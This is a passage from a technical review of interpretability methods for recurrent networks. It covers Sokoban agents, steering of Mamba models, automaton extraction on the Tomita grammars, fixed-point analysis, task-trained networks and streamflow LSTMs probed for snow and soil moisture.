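Bush and colleagues agree with both papers by Taufeeque and colleagues that the agent stores a plan and follows it, but they differ on how it finds one. Bush and colleagues describe a search that extends paths from boxes and targets at the same time and evaluates them. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent compared the values of several complete plans, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. In 2025, they examined the weights and found some that extend a path by one square and others that make competing directions suppress each other. When they removed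 the weights connecting "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active, as expected if those weights cause the suppression.

The account also predicts that if the agent fails on much larger boards because long paths fade before they are complete, strengthening the weights that extend paths should help. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 allowed an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. We can't judge from one level how often this works, but the result would be surprising if the researchers had misunderstood those weights.

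### Mamba and RWKV

Claims about units are harder to test in recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV, because a word can have far more causes than a move in Sokoban. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applies three methods developed for transformers to both models. Only one, contrastive activation addition, changes the model's behaviour. The experimenter runs the model on pairs of examples, such as truthful and invented answers, and averages the difference in internal activity. Adding this average during a new run should make the model's answers more like those on one side of the pairs. The other two methods use probes to test what the model's state contains. One reads predicted words from intermediate layers, and the other recovers the right answer from a model trained to give wrong ones.

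Those activity differences come from the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to while the model processes the current word. Transformers have one too, but a recurrent model also carries a state from one word to the next. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), research on transformers hasn't addressed how this state stores information or how to trace causes through its updates.

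The effect of changing the state depends on whether the change is made once or at every word. A single change fades as the state decays, so it may fail. Repeated changes add up, reaching ten times the size of a single change if each step keeps 90% of the state, and may succeed by overwhelming the rest of the state.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports success rates for changing the answers several such models give. Changing both the residual stream and the recurrent state raised the number of successes from 114 of 335 to 333 for Mamba-2, and from 130 of 621 to all 621 for Nemotron. No comparable figures seem to exist for RWKV.

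A random change is unlikely to produce one particular word out of thousands, so chance is a smaller concern here than in a level with two routes. But a success rate near 100% can also mean that the change acts almost directly on the output, like the next-action channels in Sokoban. The result would then show that the experimenter can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses the state in this way. Copying the state from a run in which the model gives the other answer on its own would be a fairer test, because the model can produce that state itself.

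Mamba-3 was much harder to control. Changing only the state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and changing the state and the residual stream together never did. If each change is about the right size on its own, the two together may be too large and produce activations that never occur in normal use. Repeating the trials with both changes at half strength would test this.

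## Recovering a known automaton or dynamical system from a trained network

Removing a unit can show what that unit contributes, but not how the whole network computes its output from a sequence. Some researchers try to describe the entire computation, either as a small automaton that produces the same outputs or as a map of where the network's state moves and where it settles. If they trained the network on a rule they chose, they can compare the description with that rule.

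### Two clusters for even and odd

A finite automaton, like the one that Hao built into an LSTM by hand, moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a string, and accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Two states are enough to decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Each 1 switches the automaton between "even" and "odd", and each 0 leaves the state unchanged.

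The usual test languages are the seven Tomita grammars, which are rules for strings of 0s and 1s.

| Grammar | Strings in the language | States in the smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | "10" repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 |
| 4 | No "000" anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | The number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
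| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these runs can be empty) | 5 |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Grammar 6 needs only three states, but changing any single letter of a string in the language takes it out of the language, so a network has to track every letter exactly. In grammar 4, changing any single letter of "10110" leaves it in the language.

To extract an automaton, the experimenter runs the network on many strings, records its state after every letter and groups similar states into clusters. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton, and the recorded runs show which cluster follows which after each letter. The even-or-odd task, known as parity, is simple enough for a network with one unit:

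$$h_t = \tanh(2 s_t h_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is 1 when the letter is 0, and −1 when the letter is 1. The state starts at 0.9, and the network outputs "even" if the final state is positive. It runs as follows on the string "1011".

| Letter read | Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | 0.900 | −0.947 | −0.956 | 0.957 | −0.957 |

The states form one positive and one negative cluster. A 1 always moves the state to the other cluster, and a 0 in the negative cluster keeps it there. In this string, no 0 occurs while the state is in the positive cluster, so the experimenter needs another string, such as "0", which moves the state from 0.900 to 0.947. The result is the two-state automaton for parity. If finer clustering gave the starting state its own cluster, the automaton would have three states, and a standard procedure would merge the two positive ones because they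 give the same answers whatever letters follow.

*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) extracted automata from several kinds of recurrent network trained on all seven grammars. For most networks, extraction got worse as the grammars became more complex, and only certain networks gave satisfactory automata on the most complex ones. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) describes an evaluation of this kind, which uses one clustering method throughout and varies the grammar and the network. This allows it to compare networks, but not to establish which extraction method is best. The same paper reports that the hidden layer's initial values make very little difference.

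An extracted automaton can be wrong because the extraction failed or because the network never learned the grammar. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to compare the automaton's answers with the network's as well as with the correct ones.

### Right on every short string

A network can pass a large test without having learned the language. Suppose training had produced a slightly different parity network:

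$$h_t = \tanh(s_t h_{t-1} + 0.05)$$

This network also starts at 0.9 and gives the right answer for all 4,094 strings of up to 11 letters, but the added 0.05 pushes the state upwards at every step. After a 1, the state is −0.691. Ten 0s later it has risen to −0.023, and one more 0 takes it to 0.027, so the network wrongly answers "even" for a string with a single 1.

If the experimenter clusters the states from shorter strings, the result is again the two-state automaton for parity. This automaton describes the intended language perfectly but describes the network incorrectly. Agreement with the known rule is therefore not enough to validate an extraction method, because the method might return a simple rule even when the network follows a more complicated one.

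*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) applies a classic procedure for learning automata to a trained network. The procedure chooses strings and records whether the network accepts them. It treats two prefixes as the same state if, for every ending tried so far, the network accepts both of the resulting strings or rejects both. For parity, "0" and "11" behave like the empty string and "1" doesn't, which gives two states.

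The procedure then looks for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. If it finds one, it splits a state and continues. In the faulty parity network, "1" and "1 followed by ten 0s" are first assigned to the same state because the network outputs "odd" for both. After another 0, the output is still "odd" for the first string but "even" for the second, so the two strings must lead to different states. The counterexample improves the description and exposes the network's mistake, which the test on short strings missed.

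Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. There are infinitely many strings, and the network's state is continuous, so the search can cover only some of the strings and states.

An automaton can also be the wrong kind of description. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained an LSTM on *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s, and the network uses a counter. An automaton that gives the same answers up to a given length would need a separate state for each count, so it could be completely accurate up to that length without showing that the network is counting.

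### Where the state stops moving

A second kind of description treats the network as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a state from one step to the next. Its key features are fixed points, the states that the rule leaves unchanged. If $F$ is the network's update and the input stays at $x^*$, a fixed point $h^*$ satisfies $h^* = F(h^*, x^*)$.

To find one, the experimenter searches for states that barely move, by minimising

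$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h, x^*) - h \rVert^2$$

When the first parity network reads only 0s, its update is tanh(2*h*). A search that starts at 0.5 moves through states like these.

| State | Next state | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.0342 |
| 0.8 | 0.922 | 0.0074 |
| 0.95 | 0.956 | 0.00002 |
| 0.9575 | 0.9575 | 0 |

Running the network would also lead to 0.9575. But a search that starts at 0.2 moves down to zero, a fixed point that running the network would never reveal because the state moves away from it. By symmetry, there is a third fixed point at −0.9575.

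Near a fixed point, the experimenter can replace the network with a linear approximation:

$$h_t \approx h^* + J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. With one unit, it is a slope. At ±0.9575 the slope is 0.17, so a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to 0.017 in one step and the fixed point is stable. At zero the slope is 2, so disturbances double and that fixed point is unstable. The two stable points represent "even" and "odd", and the unstable point is the boundary between them.

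With many units, the eigenvalues of $J$ replace the slope. Disturbances in an eigenvalue's direction shrink if its magnitude is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. A complex eigenvalue means that the state rotates.

The same analysis reveals the fault in the second parity network. When it reads 0s, its only fixed point is at 0.50, so it has no stable memory of "odd". A search that starts at −0.9 can stall near −0.05, where the gradient of $q$ is zero but the state still moves by 0.05 per step. Researchers often accept approximate fixed points, where the state moves very slowly compared with the task. If their tolerance is too loose, they would mistake the point near −0.05 for a memory the network doesn't have.

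### Eight corners of a cube

Sussillo and Barak (2013) used fixed points to explain networks trained on a flip-flop task, a small test of memory. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues repeated the analysis on a much larger scale in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). The network has three inputs, which are usually zero but occasionally pulse to 1 or −1. Each of its three outputs must show the last pulse on the corresponding input. There are therefore eight possible combinations of correct outputs, and one would expect the network to have a separate memory for each.

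They trained 2,880 networks on the task, using 30 random starting points for each of 96 combinations of settings. The settings included four architectures, among them the simple recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable points lay between these, and from them the state moves towards one corner or another.

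To check this map, the experimenters started each network a small distance from one of its fixed points and ran it to see where its state went. They repeated this 100 times per point and graphed which points led to which. The graphs were very similar across architectures. This is much better evidence than a picture of a cube, because the experimenters set the state themselves and the network then did what the map predicted.

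The similarity applies only to the networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues kept. They discarded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. The discarded networks were less than 10% of the population, but they were also the most likely to have solved the task differently.

The shape of the cube, unlike its layout, varied with the architecture. A common way to compare two networks is to find a linear transformation that aligns their states. By such a measure, a trained and an untrained network of the same architecture could be more similar than two trained networks of different architectures. High similarity therefore doesn't show that two networks compute the same way.

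In another task, the networks had to turn a constant input into a sine wave of a given frequency. Each input had one fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and the eigenvalues there predicted how fast the state should rotate. The predicted frequencies followed the target frequencies with small but systematic deviations. Because the experimenter set the target frequency, this task tests the analysis quantitatively as well as qualitatively.

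### Adding up words along a line

A network that has to remember a quantity needs more than a few separate fixed points. It can use a line attractor, a continuous line of fixed points that the state returns to from either side. Take two units with the update

$$h_t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1}$$

The state (0.6, 0.2) moves to (0.5, 0.3), then to (0.45, 0.35), and settles at (0.4, 0.4). The states with two equal entries form a line of fixed points. The eigenvalue along this line is 1, so the state keeps its position along it. The eigenvalue across the line is 0.5, so the distance to the line halves at each step. If each positive word in a review adds 0.1 to both units and each negative word subtracts 0.1, the position on the line is a running total of the sentiment.

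Maheswaranathan's group found in another 2019 study that networks trained to classify sentiment accumulate their inputs along line attractors, as Torre, Viscione and colleagues note in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025). The largest eigenvalue in a trained network is unlikely to be exactly 1, and small differences affect how long a word's contribution lasts. After 20 more words, the contribution keeps 82% of its size if the eigenvalue is 0.99, but only 12% if it is 0.9.

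An experimenter can test this account by moving the state. Moving it along the line should change the final score by almost the same amount after the fifth word as after the fifteenth. If enough words follow, moving it across the line should have no effect by the end.

Even if both predictions hold, sentiment is an easy test of this kind of explanation. Classifiers that see each word separately do nearly as well as LSTMs on film reviews, so it is not very surprising that an LSTM mostly adds up the effects of individual words. A phrase such as "not good" is a better test, because "not" has to change the effect of the next word, which a running total alone can't do.

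### Random switching without a state for each state

Torre and colleagues chose a task based on hidden Markov models, for which the obvious guess about the mechanism turned out to be wrong. A hidden Markov model switches at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at every step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. Their simplest model has two states. It stays in its current state with probability 0.95, and each state emits its preferred symbol 99% of the time.

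Torre and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model. The networks they analysed had 150 units, and their only input was 100 random numbers at each step. Since Torre and colleagues had set the model's probabilities, they knew what the outputs should look like, but not how a network would produce them. One might expect the network to have a stable fixed point for each hidden state.

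The trained networks always settled at a single fixed point without noise, but their state moved around a closed orbit when noise was present. In the two-state case, it stayed for a while in one slow region, crossed quickly to another, and later returned. A different symbol was more likely in each region.

An analysis with the noise set to zero, the usual way to search for fixed points, would have missed almost all of this. Torre and colleagues therefore started many short, noisy runs from different states and measured how many steps it took for the most likely symbol to change. It took more than eight steps in the slow regions, two to eight in the "kick-zones" at their edges, and fewer than two during the crossing.

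They also restarted the network from the same state with different noise. Runs that started in a slow region spread out, and some crossed while others stayed. Runs that started partway through a crossing all followed nearly the same path. This supports the claim that noise determines when the network switches but hardly affects the crossing.

In the network for the two-state model, they traced the switching to two groups of three "kick neurons", one group for each direction. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate noise and drive the kick neurons. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the state in its current region, and so did removing the noise that reached the larger groups. Doubling the activity of the kick neurons made the state overshoot the opposite region. Changing neurons outside these groups left the switching intact.

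These interventions are strong evidence for the account because increases and decreases had different effects, as it predicts, and the control had neither effect. They are much weaker evidence that the network is equivalent to the hidden Markov model. Three of the four statistics used to compare the outputs were the frequency of each symbol, the frequency of each pair of consecutive symbols and the share of steps at which the symbol changed. A machine that switched exactly every 20 steps would have nearly the same values for all three as the model, which has a 5% chance of switching at each step.

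This matters because Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as *quasi-periodic*, while the time the model spends in a state varies widely. The model leaves a state after a single step 5% of the time, and stays for more than 60 steps about as often. A histogram of these durations would show how well the network reproduces them. The fourth statistic compares whole sequences, so it might detect a difference in durations but wouldn't identify it as one.

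For models with more hidden states in a row, the networks produced the intermediate probabilities by changing how the output layer reads the orbit, not by adding more slow regions. Counting slow regions would therefore have given the wrong number of hidden states.

### One task, several mechanisms

The hidden Markov study shows that a known task can have an unexpected solution, but a task can also have several solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings learned qualitatively different solutions to the same task, and that these solutions fell into a handful of types. Researchers call this variation *solution degeneracy*.

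Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what increases or decreases solution degeneracy. They trained 3,400 simple recurrent networks, 50 for each condition, on four tasks: the flip-flop task, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses after a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They stopped training when the networks reached about the same error.

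They then measured how much the networks differed in three respects. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the sequence or the delay and recorded the spread of the errors. For weights, they measured the distance between two weight matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network's activity over time and measured how far apart the rules were after the rotation that best aligned them.

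| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty that favours simpler weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal representations from their random initial state. More feature learning made different networks' dynamics more alike on ordinary sequences but their errors more varied on longer ones. Two networks can therefore have similar dynamics in every recorded run and still fail differently on new data. Huang and colleagues suggest that overfitting may be partly responsible.

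The result for larger networks needs careful interpretation because the experiments kept the strength of feature learning constant as the networks grew. With standard training, larger networks tend to learn fewer new features, which can make their dynamics more varied.

These findings are compatible with the very similar fixed points in the flip-flop networks, because the two studies measure different things. Two networks can have fixed points at the same eight corners but approach them at different speeds or along different paths. Huang and colleagues' measure would then differ between the networks, even though a graph of which points lead to which would be the same.

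The task does not require even the shared layout. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to train a series of networks, penalizing each one if the activity of earlier networks can predict its own. The resulting networks still solved standard tasks, but without stable fixed points, and they kept information in continually changing patterns of activity. Some also did better on difficult conditions outside the training data. The similarity across thousands of networks therefore reflects the solutions ordinary training tends to produce, not only the task's requirements.

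To explain how recurrent networks in general solve a task, an experimenter should therefore train several and count how many share the mechanism. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) makes the same recommendation, after finding several internal structures for a single task and training objective. Someone with one trained LSTM still needs to analyze that network, because the most common solution is only a good first guess at how it works.

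### Matching the activity with the wrong dynamics

Neuroscientists face a harder version of the problem because they can record a brain's activity but cannot directly observe the rules that produce it. They often fit a recurrent model to the recordings and then interpret the model. This tells them about the brain's rules only if a model that reproduces the activity also follows the same rules, and experiments on simulated systems show that it may not.

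Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) built the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* to test such models. They train a network on a task and keep it as the ground truth. They then simulate the spikes of a set of neurons from the network's internal activity, fit a second model to the spikes, and compare that model with the original network. The 2026 version, renamed *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, has five simulated systems.

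| System | What the network does | What makes it a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Three-bit flip-flop | Remembers the last pulse on three channels | Simple and well understood |
| MultiTask | Performs 15 small cognitive tasks | Reuses the same structures across tasks |
| RandomTarget | Moves a simulated arm with six muscles | Its inputs depend on its own outputs |
| PhaseCodedMemory | Stores a cue in the timing of an oscillation | Rhythmic activity and rarely firing neurons |
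| ChaoticDelayedMatching | Compares two cues separated by a delay | Small disturbances grow quickly |

The most familiar measure is *Rate R²*, the share of the variation in the neurons' true firing rates that the model reproduces. *State R²* is the share of the variation in the model's internal state that a linear function of the true state can explain. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the true state is a single number, and the model's state contains this number and a second, unrelated one that doesn't affect its output. If the second accounts for 40% of the variation in the model's state, Rate R² is 1 but State R² is 0.6. State R² can't detect missing features. A model that tracks only one of three bits could score 1 on it, so both measures are necessary.

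Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, found this kind of mismatch in GRUs. They simulated neurons driven by a three-variable chaotic system. A GRU-based model needed ten units to reproduce the firing rates as well as a three-dimensional neural differential equation did, which learns the state's rate of change instead of the next state. No GRU had a State R² above 0.69, even with 50 units, while the differential equation reached 0.94. Much of the GRUs' internal activity therefore had no counterpart in the simulated system.

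Choosing the model with the best predictions can even make recovery worse. On PhaseCodedMemory, making the model larger raised Rate R² from 0.68 to 0.77 but lowered State R² from 0.97 to 0.92. The model's internal activity suggested that it stored the cue in how strongly the neurons fired, although the true network stored it in the timing of their firing. State R² was still high at 0.92, so even this measure didn't clearly indicate the error.

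The problem is harder when the inputs are unknown. For example, a one-bit memory switches to 1 or −1 after a brief pulse and stays there. A model could reproduce this activity by storing the bit, or it could have no memory and rely on an inferred constant input of 1 or −1 between pulses. Both models fit the activity perfectly, but only the first would hold its value if the input stopped.

Versteeg and colleagues studied models that infer their own inputs on the flip-flop task. The models produced activity almost identical to the true network's whether or not their inferred inputs were accurate. However, only those with accurate inputs had the expected fixed points, and the others had none of the relevant ones. *Input R²* detects inaccurate inputs by comparing them with the true ones, but the true inputs to a brain are rarely known.

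Fitted models don't always fail in this way. Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, fitted a model to activity from a network trained to remember a direction, one of the MultiTask problems. The fitted model reproduced the activity with an R² of 0.94, and its fixed points formed an approximate ring much like the original's. They judged this similarity by shape, which is less exact than comparing how quickly each system returns to its ring after a disturbance. That comparison would be worthwhile because *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* reports that fitted models can match the data without preserving the original's characteristic timescales.

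Someone who explains their own LSTM has its weights, states and inputs, so they don't have to infer any of these from its activity. But if they treat the LSTM as a model of another system, they still have to infer how that system works from its activity. An LSTM can predict a patient's blood pressure accurately with internal quantities that correspond to nothing in the body, so a faithful explanation of the LSTM would be a wrong explanation of the patient.

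## Comparing streamflow LSTMs with hydrological knowledge

Rivers are a good subject for comparing an LSTM with the system it models, because hydrologists know a lot about how rain and snow become river flow. Researchers have used this knowledge to evaluate both heatmaps and claims about individual LSTM cells.

### A year of weather and one day of flow

The task is to predict a river's flow on one day from the past year's weather. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) gave an LSTM 365 days of precipitation, solar radiation, minimum and maximum temperature, and vapour pressure. The output is the flow divided by the area of the basin, the land that drains into the river, so that rain, snow and flow are all measured in millimetres of water.

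The same 20 mm of precipitation can affect the river differently. If it falls as snow in January, it may not reach the river until April. If it falls as rain, dry soil absorbs most of it, while wet soil passes it on quickly. A good prediction therefore depends on how much water the basin already holds as snow and in the soil. The network receives neither quantity as input, but it could estimate both from past weather. An LSTM seems well suited to this, since a cell can gain, keep and release its contents much as a snowpack does.

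Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate LSTM with 10 units for each of two American rivers. In the Clearwater basin, 56% of precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing, and in the much smaller Little River basin none does. They measured accuracy with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat{Q}_t - Q_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_t - \bar{Q})^2}$$

where $\hat{Q}_t$ is the predicted flow, $Q_t$ the observed flow and $\bar{Q}$ its average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. On about 13 years of test data, the two networks scored 0.76 and 0.72.

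### How many days influence the prediction

Kratzert and colleagues used integrated gradients, with average weather as the baseline, to find out how much of the past year each prediction depends on. They summed the five inputs' relevances for each day, then looked for the earliest day on which this total changed by more than 0.002 from one day to the next.

For the Clearwater, the influence reached back less than 10 to 20 days in late summer and 140 to 150 days during the spring melt. This fits the hydrology, because the meltwater fell as snow over the whole winter. But for the Little River, which has no snow, the influence also reached back about 120 days at its peak during the wet season. A long influence is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned about snow. The sharp drop after the Clearwater's melt is more specific to snow, since the influence declined more slowly for the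 Little River.

The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the seasonal pattern, because relevances are probably larger when the river is high. Suppose relevance falls by 5% with each day further back. If the latest day has a relevance of 1, the daily change stays above 0.002 for about 63 days. If every relevance is a tenth as large, the change stays above 0.002 for only about 18 days, although each day's share of the total is the same. A threshold relative to the total relevance would be safer.

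### A cell that behaves like snow

Kratzert and colleagues then compared the cells with three stores of water: snow, upper soil moisture and deeper groundwater. They had no measurements of these, so they used values from an established hydrological model. In both basins, several cells had correlations above 0.5 with at least one store.

They also applied integrated gradients to the value of the cell most closely correlated with snow, instead of to the flow. Precipitation raised the value and solar radiation lowered it, mostly at temperatures around or below freezing. The cell began to fill as temperatures fell in October 1999 and emptied as they rose again. This is better evidence than the correlation, because either input could have had the opposite effect from the one expected for snow. However, it comes from a single example of a cell they had selected for its correlation with snow.

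Unexpectedly, the cells correlated more strongly with groundwater in the Little River basin, where groundwater supplies 44% of the flow, than in the Clearwater, where it supplies 66%. Kratzert and colleagues say they can't explain this.

### Soil moisture from 64 cells

A network could store information about snow across several cells, for example as the difference between two cells' values. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, therefore trained linear probes on the whole cell state.

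A single LSTM with 64 cells modelled streamflow in 669 British basins. Its daily inputs were precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited). It also received 21 fixed attributes of each basin, such as soil type. Each probe predicted one quantity from a weighted sum of the cells' values, with the same weights for every basin. The target values came from ERA5-Land, a dataset of soil moisture and snow calculated from reconstructed weather.

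The table gives the correlations between probe and target for four soil layers. In one control experiment, Lees and colleagues trained the probe on the state from a different basin, and in the other they shifted the state by 180 days. The original scores in the controls differ slightly from the main results.

| Soil depth | Main result (median) | Controls: original | Another basin's state | State shifted 180 days |
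|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

For snow, the median correlation was 0.84 across the 33 basins where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. The probe therefore explains 71% of the variation, the square of the correlation, and not 84% as Lees and colleagues state. When they trained a snow probe on all 669 basins, its weights all became zero, which shows that a probe can fail even when the information is there.

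Because ERA5-Land calculates soil moisture from weather, any good summary of recent weather is likely to correlate with it. Satellite estimates are a more independent check. The median correlation with them was 0.64, higher than the median correlation of 0.50 between the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land.

The linear probe tracked changes in soil moisture but often misestimated a basin's average wetness. A small neural network probe estimated the average much better. However, the LSTM's state may also reflect the basin's fixed attributes, so a flexible probe could use them to identify the basin and output the average wetness it learned for that basin in training.

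### A probe that detects only the season

A probe can appear to find information about snow in a network that has none. For example, a cell might only follow the seasons in a basin where a snowy winter is followed by a mild one.

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell, both years | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Snow in the first year (mm) | 120 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow in the second year (mm) | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
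| Best linear probe (mm) | 75 | 30 | −15 | 30 |

The probe's correlation with snow is 0.80, but it predicts 75 mm for both Januaries, although the first had twice as much snow as the second. If we subtract each month's average, the January snow values become 30 and −30, while the cell's values both become zero, so the probe can't use them to distinguish the two Januaries.

Shifting the state by 180 days wouldn't reveal that the cell tracks only the season. The cell's values would become −1, 0, 1 and 0, and a retrained probe could reverse its weight and score 0.80 again. The scores after the shift in Lees and colleagues' experiment, from 0.26 to 0.63, could therefore come entirely from the season. But the original scores are much higher, so the state must contain information about soil moisture beyond the time of year.

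Lees and colleagues report these controls only for soil moisture, so it is unclear how much of the 0.84 for snow comes from the season. British snow often melts and returns within a winter, so the season alone would probably predict it less well than in the example. A probe that receives only the date would show how well the season predicts snow.

### What an untrained network would score

An LSTM might also contain soil moisture without having learned anything about rivers. Suppose soil keeps a fraction $a$ of its water each day and gains the day's rain, while a cell with fixed gates keeps a fraction $f$ of its contents and gains the same rain. If rainfall is independent from day to day, the correlation between the two is

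$$r = \frac{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-f^2)}}{1-af}$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $f = 0.9$, the correlation is 0.94. Even with $f = 0.5$, it is 0.52, and a probe can combine many cells with different values of $f$. A network with random weights could therefore score well if its forget gates were fairly open. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much training improves the score, but neither Kratzert and colleagues nor Lees and colleagues report this comparison.

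A control task tests the probe by training it on a target that the network's state can't contain, such as a randomly generated series that changes as slowly as soil moisture. If the probe fits this series too, it is flexible enough to fit almost any target. Using another basin's state is a weaker control, because nearby basins have similar weather and soil moisture.

### From the state to the river

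Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that the state contains a quantity. Lees and colleagues argue that the states must be useful to the network because training shaped them to reduce the error in predicted flow. This is reasonable for the state as a whole, but a probe can pick out a by-product that has little effect on the output.

In *Interpreting LSTM and MC-LSTM internal states with hydrological physics*, González Planet and Juez (2026) studied four basins in the Spanish Pyrenees with a mass-conserving LSTM, which accounts for all the water it receives. Some cells had correlations above 0.5 with snow. Others reproduced the variability of evapotranspiration, though with a low correlation over time, and contributed little to the output. González Planet and Juez consider this small contribution consistent with water that evaporates before reaching the river. But cells the network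 hardly uses would also contribute little, so the role of these cells is ambiguous.

Interventions can separate these cases if they change the stored information without disrupting everything else. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) compares several interventions on networks with an LSTM-type memory cell. Freezing the cell or closing its output gate also caused errors on questions that needed no memory, so those errors didn't show what the memory was for. Replacing the cell state with one from another input was more informative because it caused little general disruption in five of the six networks. In those five, the swap lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points when both inputs had the same correct answer.

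An experimenter could try a similar swap on a streamflow LSTM by taking the state on 1 April of a mild year and replacing its component along the snow probe's direction with the one from 1 April of a year with 100 mm more snow. If the network uses this information, its predicted flow over the following weeks should rise by a total of 100 mm minus what evaporates or stays in the ground, and the extra flow should appear only when it is warm enough for snow to melt. A cell that only followed the season would have the same value on 1 April of both years, so swapping it would change nothing. None of the streamflow studies described here reports such a test.

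### Accurate networks with strange responses

In *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) changed the weather inputs instead of the LSTM's state. They measured how predicted flow responds to isolated changes in precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration in 672 North American basins where the LSTM predicted well. In over 70% of the rain-dominated basins, a short rise in temperature increased the predicted flow even without rain, although warmth should usually increase evaporation and leave less water for the river. In snowy basins, the predicted flow often responded to potential evapotranspiration as if it caused snowmelt. Bayati and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the LSTM may not separate the effects of weather from those of the season.

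Changing one input at a time can be misleading, because temperature and potential evapotranspiration normally rise together. A network might add 1 to the predicted flow for a warm day's temperature and subtract 2 for its potential evapotranspiration. The predicted flow would correctly fall by 1 on a real warm day, but rise by 1 if only the temperature were raised. This can't explain every case if raising either input alone increases the predicted flow in the same basin. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, a longer account of the research, reports positive effects for rises in either input. Raising both together would test the explanation directly.

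Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, proposes using the same statistical method to extract the response to rainfall from both predicted and observed flow. The network's behaviour can then be compared with the river's observed response as well as with a hydrologist's expectations.

Some physical tests don't apply to a network that predicts only flow. *HydroTuring* (2026) presents 37 tests of whether models obey physical principles such as the conservation of water, and applies them to a published flood-forecasting LSTM. The network passed 5 tests, failed 6, and lacked the inputs or outputs needed for the other 26. The tests used artificial weather and the attributes of an average basin, so some failures may not occur in normal use.

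In *The Unreliable Narrator*, Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026) found that changing software versions changed the cell states of newly trained LSTMs, even with the same training data and random seed. In one basin, the NSE stayed at 0.88 ± 0.01 while the averages and spread of the cell states varied noticeably. When they treated the basin as if it had no flow records, the NSE also became unstable, at 0.31 ± 0.15. They argue that researchers should establish stability before giving internal states a physical meaning.

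This objection is good against claims about a particular cell but weaker against probes. If one network stores snow as a positive number and another as a negative one, the cells have different averages, but a probe can recover snow from both equally well. Lees and colleagues say their results held for different random seeds. Retraining the probes in each software environment would show whether the information is present there too.

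Networks can also reach similar accuracy using different inputs. Chen, Mudd and Moulds (2025) found in *Equifinality in River Discharge Prediction Revealed Through Explainable AI* that LSTMs for British rivers relied on different combinations of correlated features. Smaller networks might vary less. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) reports that compact models with one or two stores plus snow units can approach the accuracy of an LSTM trained on a single basin.

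### When a faithful explanation looks wrong

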